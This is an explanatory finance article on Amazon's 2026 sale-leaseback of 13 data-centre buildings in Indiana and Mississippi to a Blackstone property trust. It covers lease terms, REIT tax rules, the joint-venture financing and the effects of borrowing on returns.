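# The 2026 sale and leaseback of 13 Amazon data centres to a Blackstone trust

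## Sale-leasebacks, data-centre buildings and property trusts

On 16 November 2026 Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (BXDC), a listed American property company, announced an agreement to buy 75.1% of two joint ventures that will own 13 new Amazon data-centre buildings. According to the trust's *Form 8-K* (2026), its notice to the US securities regulator, Amazon will keep the other 24.9% and rent all 13 buildings back for initial terms averaging 12 years, in a deal that values them at $5.0 billion.

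The buildings are for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power over the internet. Amazon is a hyperscaler, one of the few companies, along with Microsoft, Google and Meta, that run cloud computing at the largest scale. Blackstone, which manages BXDC, is an investment firm that puts clients' money mainly into property, private companies and private loans. It manages about $1.3 trillion, according to Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's *Company Presentation* (2026).

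### How a sale-leaseback works

In a sale-leaseback, an owner sells a property and immediately rents it back from the buyer. Suppose a firm sells its building to an investor for $100 million and signs a lease the same day at $7 million a year. The firm stays in the building and has $100 million to spend on something else, but it no longer owns the property and must pay rent for as long as the lease runs.

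How much of the $7 million rent the investor keeps each year depends on who pays for property tax, insurance and upkeep. Amazon is to sign a triple-net lease, under which the tenant pays all three on top of the rent. Property investors measure a property's income by its net operating income, which is the yearly rent minus the running costs the owner pays. Under a triple-net lease this is close to the rent itself, so about $7 million here. If the lease left the investor with $1.5 million of yearly costs, net operating income would be $5.5 million.

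The capitalisation rate is the first year's net operating income divided by the property's price, or 7% in the example. For a given income, the rate falls as the price rises. An investor who would accept 5% would pay $140 million for the same $7 million a year, while one who wanted 10% would pay $70 million. Amazon is selling its buildings at a rate of 7.0%. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *数据中心出表、永久资本入场 黑石与亚马逊50亿美元售后回租局* (2026), converts this into about $350 million of net operating income a year.

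The 7% differs from interest on a $100 million loan because a lender would get the $100 million back at the end, while the investor gets a building whose tenant may or may not renew. The building's value at that point is its residual value. Over a 12-year lease with a flat rent paid at the end of each year, and ignoring taxes and fees, the rent adds up to $84 million, which is less than the investor paid. If the building then sells for $100 million, the investor has earned 7% a year. If it sells for $50 million, the return is about 3.6% a year, and if it is worth nothing, the investor has lost $16 million. Many long leases reduce this risk with an escalator, a fixed yearly rise in the rent. At 2.5% a year, the twelve rents would total about $97 million, so the investor would still need the building to have some value at the end to make a profit.

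The investor's return is the firm's cost of raising the $100 million, so a sale-leaseback ends up costing the seller more if the building gains value after the sale and less if it loses value.

Sale-leasebacks are much older than data centres. Retail chains have long sold their shops to insurers and property companies and stayed on as tenants, and airlines routinely sell new aircraft to leasing companies and rent them back. Banks have done the same with head offices. HSBC sold its London tower in 2007 for £1.09 billion to Metrovacesa, a Spanish property company, and took a 20-year lease. When Metrovacesa could not refinance its purchase loan during the financial crisis, HSBC bought the tower back for about £250 million less than the sale price.

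Companies that sell finished property to pay for new property call this recycling capital. For example, a firm could spend $100 million on a building, sell it at cost, rent it back for $7 million a year and use the cash to build the next one. After ten rounds, it would have its $100 million back and occupy ten buildings, for which it would owe $70 million a year in rent.

### What a powered shell contains

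Unlike a shop, which is more or less one asset, a data centre consists of several assets with very different lifespans, and an investor can buy some without the others. The lifespans below are rules of thumb, and individual sites differ.

| Layer | What it consists of | In a powered shell? | Rough lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | The site and its access roads | Yes | Indefinite |
| Power connection | Grid line, substation and the utility's agreement to supply | Yes | 30 to 40 years for the equipment; the agreement has its own term |
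| Shell | Foundations, frame, walls and roof | Yes | 40 years or more |
| Cooling and electrical fit-out | Chillers, pumps, switchgear, backup generators, batteries | Usually not | 15 to 25 years, less for batteries |
| Servers and chips | Computers and the network equipment that joins them | No | 4 to 6 years |

A powered shell is a data-centre building with a power connection, which the tenant fits out with its own equipment. *Blackstone's data centre trust buys 75% of 13 AWS buildings* (Dina, 2026) uses the term in this sense for the 13 Amazon buildings. Some landlords install part of the electrical plant themselves, but the servers normally belong to the tenant. 金融界 describes Blackstone as buying the shell and not the chips in the Amazon deal.

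The gap in lifespans matters because AI chips go out of date quickly. If a set of servers lasts five years, a 40-year shell lasts as long as eight sets, and a 12-year lease covers two full sets and part of a third. Amazon pays to replace the servers. This suggests that BXDC bears the risk of obsolete chips only indirectly. If later generations need denser power or heavier cooling than the buildings can take, or if Amazon needs fewer data centres, the shells will be harder to let when the leases end.

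Tenants are also reluctant to leave because of the equipment they install. Hyperscalers often spend two to three times a building's original construction cost on their own equipment and network design, according to BXDC's registration filing as summarised by CoStar News in *Blackstone launches data center REIT in bet on AI boom* (2026). The historical renewal rate for hyperscale leases is above 90%, according to the same filing.

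Both figures come from a company that was about to sell shares, and the renewal rate deserves some caution. Any ten-year lease that has already come up for renewal dates from 2016 or earlier. Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's presentation shows the yearly volume of US data-centre leasing growing about 37-fold between 2016 and 2025, so renewals of ten-year leases probably describe a small, early part of the market. The tenant's initial spending on equipment also gives it a reason to stay only for a limited time. If Amazon replaces its servers every five years, it will have scrapped the original ones well before year 12. Its reasons to stay will then be the equipment it has installed since and the parts of the site that wear out slowly.

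Of these, the power connection may matter most. New applications for power in the top US markets now take seven years or more, according to the same presentation, so a rival cannot quickly reproduce a building that already has its supply. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *BXDC's $5 Billion AWS Deal Runs on $1.9 Billion of Cash*, says the value of the Amazon buildings after the first 12 years depends on their power contracts.

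### Why a property trust buys them

BXDC is a real estate investment trust (REIT), a company that owns property and must, under US law, distribute at least 90% of its taxable income each year. In exchange, it can deduct those dividends from the income it is taxed on, so it largely avoids corporate tax. Its shareholders pay tax on the dividends.

This tax treatment would save a REIT about $0.9 million a year on the $100 million building, assuming that it buys the building without borrowing and ignoring the value of the land and the manager's fees. An owner can deduct the cost of a commercial building over 39 years, or about $2.6 million a year, so the taxable income from $7 million of rent is about $4.4 million. An ordinary company would owe the 21% federal tax on that, while a REIT that pays the whole amount to its shareholders owes nothing. The law requires the REIT to pay out only about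 $4.0 million. On these assumptions, a REIT can afford to pay somewhat more for a rented building than an ordinary company could.

The drawback is that a REIT can save little, so it grows mostly by issuing shares or borrowing. When a tenant leaves or stops paying, the lost rent soon reduces the dividend. BXDC therefore looks for new buildings that already have a paying tenant, which avoids the risks of construction and of finding a tenant. Its presentation specifies leases of 10 to 20 years, rent rises of 2% to 3% a year and tenants with investment-grade ratings, meaning that credit-rating agencies judge them unlikely to default. According to New Project Media's *Blackstone has USD 25bn of near-term opportunities in sights*, the prospectus sets a target of 5.75% to 7% or more for the initial yield on a purchase. The Amazon deal's initial yield is 7.0%, which matches the higher figure.

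The investor's main risk depends on the length of the lease. In the $100 million example, a flat rent brings in $70 million over ten years and $140 million over twenty. With the ten-year lease, the building must be worth at least $30 million at the end for the investor to recover the purchase price. With the twenty-year lease, the rent alone returns the price, and the main danger is that the tenant stops paying before then. The tenant's credit therefore matters a lot to a landlord with a long lease, so a REIT may prefer one very strong tenant to several middling ones.

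Long leases can also cost the landlord money, because a rent that rises by a fixed 2% or 3% a year loses real value whenever inflation is higher and cannot adjust to market rents. CoStar News reports that, according to BXDC's filing, market rents for US data centres more than doubled in four years. A landlord who had signed a lease with a fixed escalator just before that rise would have received almost none of the increase.

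According to the filing, relying on a few hyperscalers would also expose shareholders to trouble at any one of them. The Amazon deal is BXDC's first acquisition, so all of its rental income will come from Amazon until it buys something else.

Powered shells were a familiar kind of property before BXDC. COPT Defense Properties, another listed REIT, develops them for hyperscalers and the US government. In *Two Maryland Hyperscale Data Center Campuses Sold*, Harrison Street Asset Management announced the sale of two campuses of powered shells with tenants in every building. Half of the investors in a survey by the property firm CBRE said they wanted to invest in powered shells and other types of large data centre, Bisnow reported in *Blackstone's Data Center REIT Hits Its $1.75B Initial Target In Debut* (2026). A hyperscaler is a tenant from the start when a developer builds a shell for it,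 whereas Amazon owned its 13 buildings before selling them and leasing them back. Dina quotes BXDC as saying that buying from hyperscalers in this way "doubles our total addressable market".

Blackstone intended the trust for small investors as well as large institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone Plans Public Company for AI Data-Center Buying Spree* (2026). Investors who bought shares when BXDC listed in May 2026 did not know which buildings they would own. A fund that raises money before choosing its investments is called a blind pool, and Bisnow, citing Bloomberg, called the trust the largest ever set up. The first buildings it chose, six months later, were nine in northern Indiana and four in Mississippi.

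## What Amazon sold and the lease it signed

The nine Indiana buildings and the four in Mississippi have a combined capacity of 647 megawatts (MW), an average of about 50 MW each. 金融界 describes this as IT capacity, meaning the power available to servers and network equipment. Cooling and other building systems also use electricity. If they add 15%, the 13 buildings would draw about 744 MW from the grid at full load, roughly three-quarters of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

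The sale was still pending in late November. According to Dina, BXDC said on 16 November that it expected to close in the fourth quarter, subject to conditions. Nine days later, Rojas (2026), in *AWS sells majority stake in data centers to Blackstone for $5 billion*, reported that completion was still expected by the end of the year. Amazon owns the buildings outright and owes no rent on them until the sale closes.

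Dina quotes BXDC's chief executive, Nick Pell, as saying that the buildings' quality, price and tenant made them a good use of the money from the trust's share sale. Prasad Kalyanaraman, vice president of AWS Infrastructure, also quoted by Dina, said the partnership would let AWS keep expanding "responsibly" while putting communities at the centre of how it builds. He gave no financial reason for selling in that statement.

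### Where the buildings are

BXDC's announcement does not name the two campuses, according to Dina, so their identity has to be inferred. Rojas places the Indiana buildings in the greater Chicago data-centre market, which crosses the state line. BXDC calls northern Indiana the fastest-growing part of that market, according to *BXDC Q3 net income $15.6M; agrees $5.0B Amazon sale-leaseback* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of the trust's 8-K filing.

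The most likely Indiana site is Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, west of South Bend. Amazon announced that project in 2024 and had several buildings running there by late 2025, well ahead of its other projects in the area. A site at Wheatfield, in Jasper County, is too new. Rojas reports that construction began there on 12 November, four days before BXDC announced that it was buying finished buildings.

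Amazon built New Carlisle largely to run its own AI chips for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. If the nine buildings are there, Anthropic may be the main user of the computers inside them, but Amazon would still owe BXDC the rent.

The Mississippi site is harder to identify. Amazon announced two campuses in Madison County, north of Jackson, in 2024, and later a project near Vicksburg. The Madison County sites started earlier, so they are more likely to have four finished buildings, but it is unclear which of the two BXDC is buying into.

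Rojas describes the sale as part of a $33 billion Amazon data-centre programme in northern Indiana. At the portfolio's average of $385 million a building, the nine Indiana buildings would be worth about $3.5 billion, or roughly a tenth of the programme. Their actual value could be quite different, since they may be larger or smaller than the Mississippi buildings.

### What stays with Amazon

Amazon keeps the servers and network equipment and continues to run the data centres, according to 金融界. It will rent all the space in the 13 buildings, so the sale should change little inside them. It also keeps 24.9% of each joint venture. There are two joint ventures and two campuses, so each joint venture will presumably own the buildings on one campus.

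The ownership of the cooling equipment is less clear. 金融界 reports that the sale includes cooling infrastructure along with the buildings and their power connections, although a powered shell usually comes without it. Ownership could matter in the 2040s, because some chillers and pumps would need replacing if Amazon stayed for the full 32 years allowed by the lease. If the joint ventures own the equipment, they and Amazon will need to have agreed who pays to replace it.

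It is also unclear how much of the land BXDC is buying. According to secwatch.observer, BXDC is buying into two campuses, while Rojas describes 13 buildings spread across two campuses. Amazon has planned around 30 buildings at New Carlisle, so if that is the Indiana site, Amazon is probably selling a group of buildings and keeping the rest. That could make it awkward for BXDC to let an empty building to one of Amazon's competitors. The new tenant would be surrounded by Amazon's property and might depend on some of its equipment, because buildings on one campus often share substations, roads and fibre-optic cables.

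### What the $5.0 billion refers to

The whole portfolio is valued at $5.0 billion, including transaction costs, according to secwatch.observer. BXDC is buying 75.1%, which is worth $3.755 billion at that valuation, and Amazon is keeping the other 24.9%, worth $1.245 billion.

Several reports treat the $5.0 billion as the price of BXDC's stake. Rojas writes that Amazon agreed to sell a majority stake for roughly $5 billion. 金融界 says Amazon gets $5 billion in cash, but later values the 75.1% stake at about $3.75 billion. Economía Digital's *Blackstone compra el 75% de dos centros de datos de Amazon* (2026) distinguishes the stake's price of 3.2 billion from the campuses' value of $5 billion. The 3.2 billion is presumably in euros, since it matches $3.755 billion at about $1.17 per euro.

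The mistake makes Amazon seem to be raising money much more cheaply than it is. If 75.1% had cost $5.0 billion, all 13 buildings would be worth about $6.66 billion, and the same first-year income of $350 million would give a capitalisation rate of 5.3% instead of 7.0%.

The joint ventures will borrow half of the purchase price, Pell said in an interview that Rojas quotes. BXDC will therefore not pay $3.755 billion in cash either.

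The $5.0 billion includes transaction costs, so the buildings themselves are worth slightly less, or about $4.95 billion if fees and taxes were 1%. BXDC says it looks for data centres worth between $250 million and $1.5 billion, according to Rojas. The average Amazon building, at $385 million, is towards the lower end of that range, but the trust is buying into 13 at once.

### Length, renewals and running costs

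Amazon's leases run for an initial 12 years, and it can renew them twice for 10 years each, which gives the 32 years mentioned in many reports. Rojas describes the extension as an option, and such options normally belong to the tenant, so Amazon could presumably leave after year 12 or year 22. The deal secures Amazon's right to use the buildings for some thirty years, as 金融界 says, but BXDC can count on only 12 years of rent.

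According to 金融界, the 12 years are also a weighted average of the initial lease terms, so some leases may be shorter and others longer. If leases providing half of the rent ran for 10 years and the rest for 14, the average would still be 12, but Amazon could give up half of the portfolio, measured by rent, after 10 years.

The rent rises by 2.75% a year, near the top of the 2% to 3% that BXDC looks for. The increases compound, so the rent in the last year of the 12-year lease is about 35% higher than in the first.

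The leases are triple net, but triple-net leases differ in who is responsible for major repairs. Some make the tenant responsible for everything, including a new roof, while others leave the roof and structure to the landlord. For new buildings, the difference is probably small during the first 12 years, but it could become expensive during the renewals.

### Who guarantees the rent

AWS guarantees the rent, according to Rojas, who cites a presentation that BXDC published with the announcement. A guarantee lets a landlord claim unpaid rent from a company other than the tenant, so the tenant named in the leases is probably another Amazon subsidiary.

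The filing also mentions the credit rating of the tenant's parent, Amazon.com, Inc., the listed company that owns AWS. According to secwatch.observer, the rating is AA, the third-highest grade from the rating agency S&P. A parent company does not automatically owe its subsidiaries' debts. Unless Amazon.com has given its own guarantee, BXDC could pursue AWS for unpaid rent but would have no direct claim on Amazon's shops or warehouses.

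The distinction has little practical effect at present. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $39.8 billion in 2024, more than 100 times the first year's rent. That figure is for a division in Amazon's accounts, which may not match the legal entity giving the guarantee, but the profit is so much larger than the rent that any mismatch hardly matters. The distinction would matter if Amazon separated AWS from the rest of the group, because BXDC would then depend on AWS's credit alone.

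Global Data Center Hub says the rent is guaranteed for 12 years, the length of the initial term. It is unclear whether AWS would also guarantee the rent during a renewal.

### The rent year by year

BXDC has published a capitalisation rate and a portfolio value but, as far as the reported terms show, no rent in dollars. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimated first-year rent of $350 million (7.0% of $5.0 billion). The following schedule increases that rent by 2.75% a year.

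| Year of lease | Rent for the year ($ million) | Total paid so far ($ million) | BXDC's 75.1% share of the year's rent ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 350 | 263 |
| 2 | 360 | 710 | 270 |
| 3 | 370 | 1,079 | 278 |
| 4 | 380 | 1,459 | 285 |
| 5 | 390 | 1,849 | 293 |
| 6 | 401 | 2,250 | 301 |
| 7 | 412 | 2,662 | 309 |
| 8 | 423 | 3,085 | 318 |
| 9 | 435 | 3,520 | 327 |
| 10 | 447 | 3,966 | 336 |
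| 11 | 459 | 4,426 | 345 |
| 12 | 472 | 4,897 | 354 |

Over 12 years Amazon would pay about $4.9 billion in rent, slightly less than the buildings' initial value. As a part-owner, it is entitled to 24.9% of the joint ventures' earnings. Its share of the first year's rent is about $87 million, before the joint ventures pay interest and other costs.

The schedule uses net operating income in place of rent. This is a reasonable approximation for a triple-net lease, but the landlord usually has some costs, such as accounting and management. If those came to 2% of the rent, Amazon would have to pay about $357 million in the first year for the joint ventures to earn $350 million.

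It also assumes that all the leases start on the same day, that the first rise comes after a full year and that every lease lasts exactly 12 years. The last assumption has little effect on the total. If half the rent came from 10-year leases and half from 14-year leases, Amazon would still pay about $4.9 billion over the initial terms, but its yearly payments would halve after year 10 unless it renewed the shorter leases.

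Rounding in the published figures adds a little more uncertainty. The $5.0 billion value could be anywhere from $4.95 billion to $5.05 billion, and the 7.0% rate anywhere from 6.95% to 7.05%. That puts the first year's rent between $344 million and $356 million, and the 12-year total between $4.8 billion and $5.0 billion. If BXDC calculated the 7.0% on the price before transaction costs, the rent would be about $3.5 million a year lower for every 1% of costs.

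The real cost of Amazon's later rent payments will depend on inflation. If prices rose by 2% a year, the $472 million due in year 12 would be worth about $379 million in first-year money, a rise in real terms. At 4% inflation, it would be worth about $306 million, a fall in real terms.

### Terms that remain undisclosed

The reported terms do not include the rent for the renewal periods, which could run for longer than the initial lease. If the 2.75% rises continued, Amazon would pay about $485 million in year 13 and $812 million in year 32, for a total of about $17.6 billion over 32 years. The leases could instead reset the rent to the market level at each renewal, or set a minimum or maximum rent.

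A renewal rent fixed in advance would favour Amazon. Suppose similar buildings cost $700 million a year to rent by year 13. Amazon could renew at $485 million and save $215 million that year. If market rents had instead fallen to $300 million, it could decline to renew, or threaten to leave in order to negotiate a lower rent. If the renewal rent were reset to the market rate, BXDC would benefit from any increase.

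It is also unknown whether Amazon can renew the leases one building at a time. If so, Amazon could keep the buildings that suit its newest equipment and hand back the others. BXDC would be safer if Amazon had to renew a whole campus or none of it.

Amazon may have some right to buy the buildings back, but neither company has disclosed one. A purchase option would let Amazon buy them at a fixed price or one set by an agreed formula. A fixed price would give Amazon much of the gain if the buildings rose in value. A purchase option could also affect whether accounting rules treat the deal as a sale. A right of first offer would be weaker, because BXDC would have to let Amazon make an offer before selling to anyone else but could reject it.

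Another missing figure is the buildings' book value, which is their value in Amazon's accounts. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon is selling at a profit. The buildings are new, so their book value is probably close to what they cost to build. At a valuation of $5.0 billion, Amazon would receive 25% more than that cost if it was $4 billion, and would break even if it was $5 billion.

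The companies have not disclosed how they will share decisions in the joint ventures. secwatch.observer describes BXDC's 75.1% as a controlling interest, but minority owners often negotiate a veto over major steps such as selling a building or taking on more debt. Amazon is unusual in being both a part-owner and the only tenant. If it had a veto over new tenants, it could stop BXDC from leasing a building to Microsoft or Google even after Amazon had moved out.

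## How the Blackstone trust pays for its stake

BXDC is buying a $3.755 billion stake but has about $2.0 billion in cash. Mortgages on the 13 buildings make up the difference, and they also affect how much cash Amazon receives and how much BXDC's shareholders earn.

### The trust and its manager

BXDC had no property when it listed in May 2026. It sold 87.5 million shares at $20 each and raised $1.75 billion, the third-largest flotation of a REIT, according to Simpson Thacher's *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Completes Initial Public Offering* (2026), a notice from the trust's law firm. The banks running the sale also used their full over-allotment option to buy another 13,119,900 shares at the same price (Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, 2026), bringing the total to about $2.01 billion before costs. Investors in the flotation also received 1% in bonus shares, so they effectively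 paid $19.80 a share, according to Renaissance Capital's *Newly-formed data center REIT Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust prices $1.75 billion IPO* (2026).

Tony Marone, the trust's chief financial officer, said on its second-quarter earnings call that the trust had raised the money before choosing any buildings so it could reach the market quickly (Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, 2026). The trust expected to invest all of the money within six to twelve months, according to Quartr's *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (BXDC) Registration filing summary* (2026). The twelve-month limit may come from tax law, which lets a REIT count the interest on newly raised money as property income for only one year.

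Blackstone also manages an older and much larger property trust, Blackstone Real Estate Income Trust (BREIT), which opened to investors in 2017 and owns warehouses, apartments and data centres. BREIT is not listed. Its investors buy shares at a value the trust calculates every month, and sell by asking the trust to buy them back, within monthly and quarterly limits. When requests exceeded those limits in late 2022, BREIT rationed repayments for more than a year. BXDC's shareholders can sell on the New York Stock Exchange on any trading day, and BXDC never has to buy the shares back. But they get only what another investor will pay, which may be well below the value of their share of the trust's assets.

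A Blackstone affiliate manages BXDC for a base fee that starts at 1% of the trust's market value, presumably per year. The percentage falls as the trust grows. At $20 a share, the fee would be about $20 million a year. Blackstone can also earn an incentive fee of 0.25% of market value if the shares are above $20 and have returned at least 8%, at an annual rate, over the quarter. If the 0.25% applies to each quarter separately, meeting both conditions for four quarters would cost shareholders about another $20 million.

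Blackstone waived both fees for the first six months. The waiver ended in mid-November, within days of the Amazon announcement, so the base fee is now payable whether or not the purchase closes.

Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's presentation describes all of these fees as tied to the performance of the shares. The link is much weaker for the base fee, which shrinks when the share price falls but is always payable. The base fee also rises when the trust issues new shares, even if doing so reduces earnings per share. Unlike a fee based on total assets, however, it does not directly give Blackstone a reason to borrow more.

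Blackstone has also invested its own money in the trust. It indicated before the flotation that it would buy $200 million of shares, or 11% of the initial offering, according to Renaissance Capital. The trust's managers said on the earnings call that Blackstone and its employees owned 11% of the shares.

### Where the cash comes from and where it goes

Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's 8-K describes an agreement, signed on 11 November, under which Amazon will contribute the buildings to the two joint ventures, both limited liability companies. In return, Amazon will get 24.9% of each and a cash payment from the ventures.

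The joint ventures need money to make that payment. Global Data Center Hub reports that new mortgages will fund half of the buildings' value, or $2.5 billion, and that BXDC will put in $1.9 billion of cash. The more detailed figures below are calculations that assume the mortgages total exactly half of $5.0 billion, the owners provide the other half in proportion to their stakes, and all of the cash goes to Amazon.

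| Source of the $5.0 billion | Amount ($ million) | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage loans to the joint ventures | 2,500 | Paid to Amazon |
| Cash from BXDC (75.1% of the equity) | 1,878 | Paid to Amazon |
| Amazon's retained equity (24.9%) | 623 | Stays in the joint ventures as part of the buildings' value |
| Total | 5,000 | Amazon receives 4,378 in cash, before costs |

(The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

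Transaction costs of 1%, or $50 million, would reduce Amazon's cash to about $4.33 billion.

Amazon receives $4.38 billion, which is more than the $3.755 billion BXDC's stake is worth. The extra $623 million is Amazon's 24.9% share of the loan. In effect, Amazon is selling three-quarters of the buildings and taking out a mortgage on the quarter it keeps. It will pay for that mortgage through the joint ventures, which must pay the lenders interest before distributing rent to their owners.

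The loan reduces the cash that BXDC needs for its stake to $1.88 billion. BXDC had total assets of about $2.0 billion at the end of June, nearly all of it in cash, so it can pay its part without issuing shares or using its own credit line. 金融界 concludes that the trust has a funding gap of nearly $2 billion, but it compares the stake's full value of $3.75 billion with the $1.75 billion that BXDC raised, which leaves out both the loan and the over-allotment shares.

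The article has a point, though, when it warns that BXDC's future dividends will suffer if it fills the gap with debt. The joint ventures' loan is that debt, and BXDC's share of it is $1.88 billion, equal to its cash contribution. Lenders on a single property usually have a claim only on the property and its rent. If this debt works the same way, BXDC could lose the buildings but would not have to repay the lenders from its other assets.

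The lenders have strong security. According to the 8-K, the parent company, Amazon.com, Inc., guarantees the rent, whereas Rojas had reported that AWS did.

### How borrowing changes the return

Reports of the deal give the size of the loan but not its interest rate. The rate matters a great deal to BXDC, because the buildings earn 7.0% of their price and the lenders are paid first. For a property yield *y*, a loan rate *r* and a share of debt *d*, the owners' return on their equity is:

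(*y* − *d* × *r*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

The joint ventures would collect $350 million in the first year, or 7.0% of the price. With half the price borrowed at 5.5%, they would pay $137.5 million in interest. That would leave $212.5 million for the owners, an 8.5% return on the $2.5 billion they had put in.

| Loan rate | Interest ($ million) | Left for both owners ($ million) | BXDC's share ($ million) | Return on equity |
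|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 138 | 213 | 160 | 8.5% |
| 6.0% | 150 | 200 | 150 | 8.0% |
| 6.5% | 163 | 188 | 141 | 7.5% |
| 7.0% | 175 | 175 | 131 | 7.0% |
| 7.5% | 188 | 163 | 122 | 6.5% |

The table covers only the first year. It assumes that the joint ventures pay interest but repay none of the loan, and it excludes Blackstone's fee and BXDC's overheads. Borrowing adds nothing to the return at a loan rate of 7.0% and reduces the return at higher rates.

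The base fee takes about one percentage point off the return. If the shares traded at $20, a fee of $20 million a year would cut BXDC's return from 8.5% to about 7.4% with a 5.5% loan, and from 7.0% to about 5.9% with a 7.0% loan. With the 7.0% loan, a shareholder would therefore earn less than the buildings do.

Borrowing also makes the owners' income grow faster than the rent. The 2.75% rent rise adds about $9.6 million in the second year. If the interest stays at $137.5 million, all the increase goes to the owners, whose income rises by 4.5%. By the sixth year they would earn about 10.5% on their original equity.

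That depends on how long the rate is fixed. If the loan lasted five years and the joint ventures could replace it only at 8%, their interest would rise to $200 million, and the return in year six would be about 8.0% instead of 10.5%. The owners would then be earning slightly less than at the start, despite five years of rent increases. 金融界 raises the same concern about refinancing and notes that fixed rent increases may not keep up with interest rates.

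Borrowing magnifies losses as well as gains. With half the price borrowed, a 20% fall in the buildings' value would cut the owners' equity by 40%.

### Why Amazon keeps 24.9%

Amazon's stake is just below 25%, which is the threshold in a tax rule for REITs. No source on the deal gives the rule as the reason for the stake's size, so the connection is an inference.

To keep its tax status, a REIT must get at least 75% of its gross income from property, mainly as rent or mortgage interest. Under section 856(d) of the US Internal Revenue Code, rent does not count towards that 75% if the REIT owns 10% or more of the tenant. Without this rule, a REIT could own an ordinary business, charge it a very high rent and turn its taxable profits into lightly taxed property income.

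BXDC has no need to own any part of Amazon, so the rule seems irrelevant at first. However, the law also counts some shares that a landlord does not actually own. Two of its provisions matter here:

- A partnership counts as owning the shares held by any partner who has 25% or more of its capital or profits.
- A company counts as owning the shares held by anyone who owns 10% or more of the company.

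US tax law normally treats a limited liability company with two owners as a partnership, so the first provision would apply to the joint ventures. Suppose Amazon kept 25% and each joint venture held its buildings through its own REIT, which is a common arrangement. The joint venture would count as owning Amazon's shares in the tenant, a subsidiary called Amazon Data Services. Because the joint venture owns the smaller REIT, that REIT would count as owning the tenant too. None of the rent would then qualify, and since Amazon is the only tenant, the smaller REIT would fail the income test. If Amazon kept 24.9% instead, the joint venture would not count as owning Amazon's shares in the tenant, and the rent would qualify.

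The case is weaker if the joint ventures own the buildings directly. BXDC would then be Amazon's partner, and when a partnership is treated as owning one partner's shares, another provision generally prevents those shares from being attributed to a different partner. On a literal reading, Amazon could keep more than 25% without disqualifying BXDC's rent. A trust whose income will come almost entirely from one tenant might still prefer to keep Amazon's stake below 25%.

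The joint ventures will have $2.5 billion of equity, so Amazon's share would reach 25% if it alone put in only about $3.3 million more, perhaps for repairs. If the tax rule is the reason for the 24.9% stake, the joint-venture agreements probably prevent this.

The rule could explain why Amazon is not keeping more, but not why it is keeping a stake at all. BXDC's limited cash may be part of the answer. Buying all of the equity would have taken $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than BXDC had. Each percentage point that Amazon keeps reduces BXDC's contribution by $25 million, so Amazon had to keep at least about 20% for BXDC to pay entirely in cash, though BXDC could also have drawn on its credit line. To stay below the tax threshold, Amazon had to keep less than 25%. Its stake is only 0.1 points below that, so a 25% limit probably determined the size of the stake, though it may not have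 been the tax limit, because contracts and other regulations sometimes use the same threshold.

### How the deal compares with BXDC's plans

The Amazon buildings average about 50 MW, within the target of 20 to 100 MW per building in BXDC's presentation. They cost much less per MW than the trust had assumed. The target range is based on an average cost of $15 million per MW, which would make a 50 MW building worth about $750 million, but the Amazon buildings average $385 million. The most likely reason is that BXDC is buying powered shells, not fully fitted data centres.

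The locations fit BXDC's stated strategy less well. Its registration filing listed Northern Virginia, Ohio, Maryland, Phoenix and Austin among the leading markets it would concentrate on, and said it had reviewed about $25 billion of possible purchases there, according to CoStar News. It then spent nearly all of its money in Indiana and Mississippi. According to the presentation, the trust will buy mainly in "Tier 1" markets, defined as large and established. BXDC can argue that northern Indiana is part of greater Chicago, one of the country's main data-centre markets. Mississippi is closer to the presentation's definition of Tier 3, a smaller or emerging market. 金融界 places both states outside the first tier and warns that this could limit the number of future buyers.

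Pell told investors on the earnings call that only 0.4% of data-centre space in the trust's target markets was vacant, but that figure is of little use for judging how easily BXDC could find a new tenant in Mississippi.

Buying first from a hyperscaler was less of a departure from what Pell had described. He said on the same call that the trust was talking to several third parties about its first purchases, and that the hyperscalers' need for capital could also create chances to work with them directly.

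BXDC is also borrowing more than it intends to in the long run. It aims to owe no more than about 40% of the value of its property, although according to its presentation it can exceed this for an acquisition. At 40% debt and a 5.5% interest rate, the Amazon buildings would return 8.0% on equity instead of 8.5%. To get back to 40% without repaying any debt, BXDC would have to own about $4.7 billion of property, counting only its share of the joint ventures, which is roughly $0.9 billion more than it will have after this deal. It would have to buy the extra property without borrowing, but a rise in the value of the buildings would reduce the amount it needs to buy.

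### The share price and the money left to invest

BXDC's shares had fallen to $15.35 by early November, about 23% below the flotation price, according to 金融界. That price valued the trust at about $1.54 billion, or about 77 cents for each dollar of the roughly $2.0 billion in cash it held at the end of June, when it had no debt. Investors may have expected Blackstone to overpay for buildings, or they may have been allowing for years of fees. A general dislike of data-centre landlords seems a less likely cause, at least up to the summer, since Pell said on the earnings call that shares in similar REITs had risen by about 30% that year.

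The shares rose after the Amazon announcement on 16 November. They were up 6.2% before the market opened, and another report put the early gain at more than 8%, according to 金融界's *黑石数字基础设施信托收购AWS合资企业75%股权 估值约50亿美元* (2026). They gained more than 9% at one point during the day but stayed below $20. A 9% rise from the early-November low would have taken them to about $16.73 and added roughly $140 million to the trust's value.

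Some of that gain may have come from BXDC's third-quarter results, published the same day, rather than from the Amazon deal. BXDC reported adjusted funds from operations, a measure of a REIT's recurring earnings, of $0.17 a share. Three analysts surveyed by the data company FactSet had expected $0.16.

The deal should increase those earnings considerably. The trust made a net profit of $15.6 million in the third quarter, according to secwatch.observer, or about 3.1% a year on $2.0 billion. Nearly all of it must have been interest on cash, because the trust owned no buildings. After the purchase, its share of the rent would bring in about $40 million a quarter with a 5.5% loan, or $33 million with a 7.0% loan, before fees and overheads.

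After spending $1.88 billion of its $2.0 billion in cash, BXDC will have around $0.1 billion left, although the exact amount depends on dividends, expenses and interest since June. If it again borrowed half of the price, it could buy about $0.2 billion of property, less than the $250 million minimum it has set for a single building.

The trust also has an unused $1 billion credit line. If it drew the full amount, spent its remaining cash and took out mortgages for half of the price, it could buy about $2.2 billion more property. Its debts would then equal about two-thirds of its property's value, far above the 40% target. The trust will therefore probably need to issue new shares for any large second purchase.

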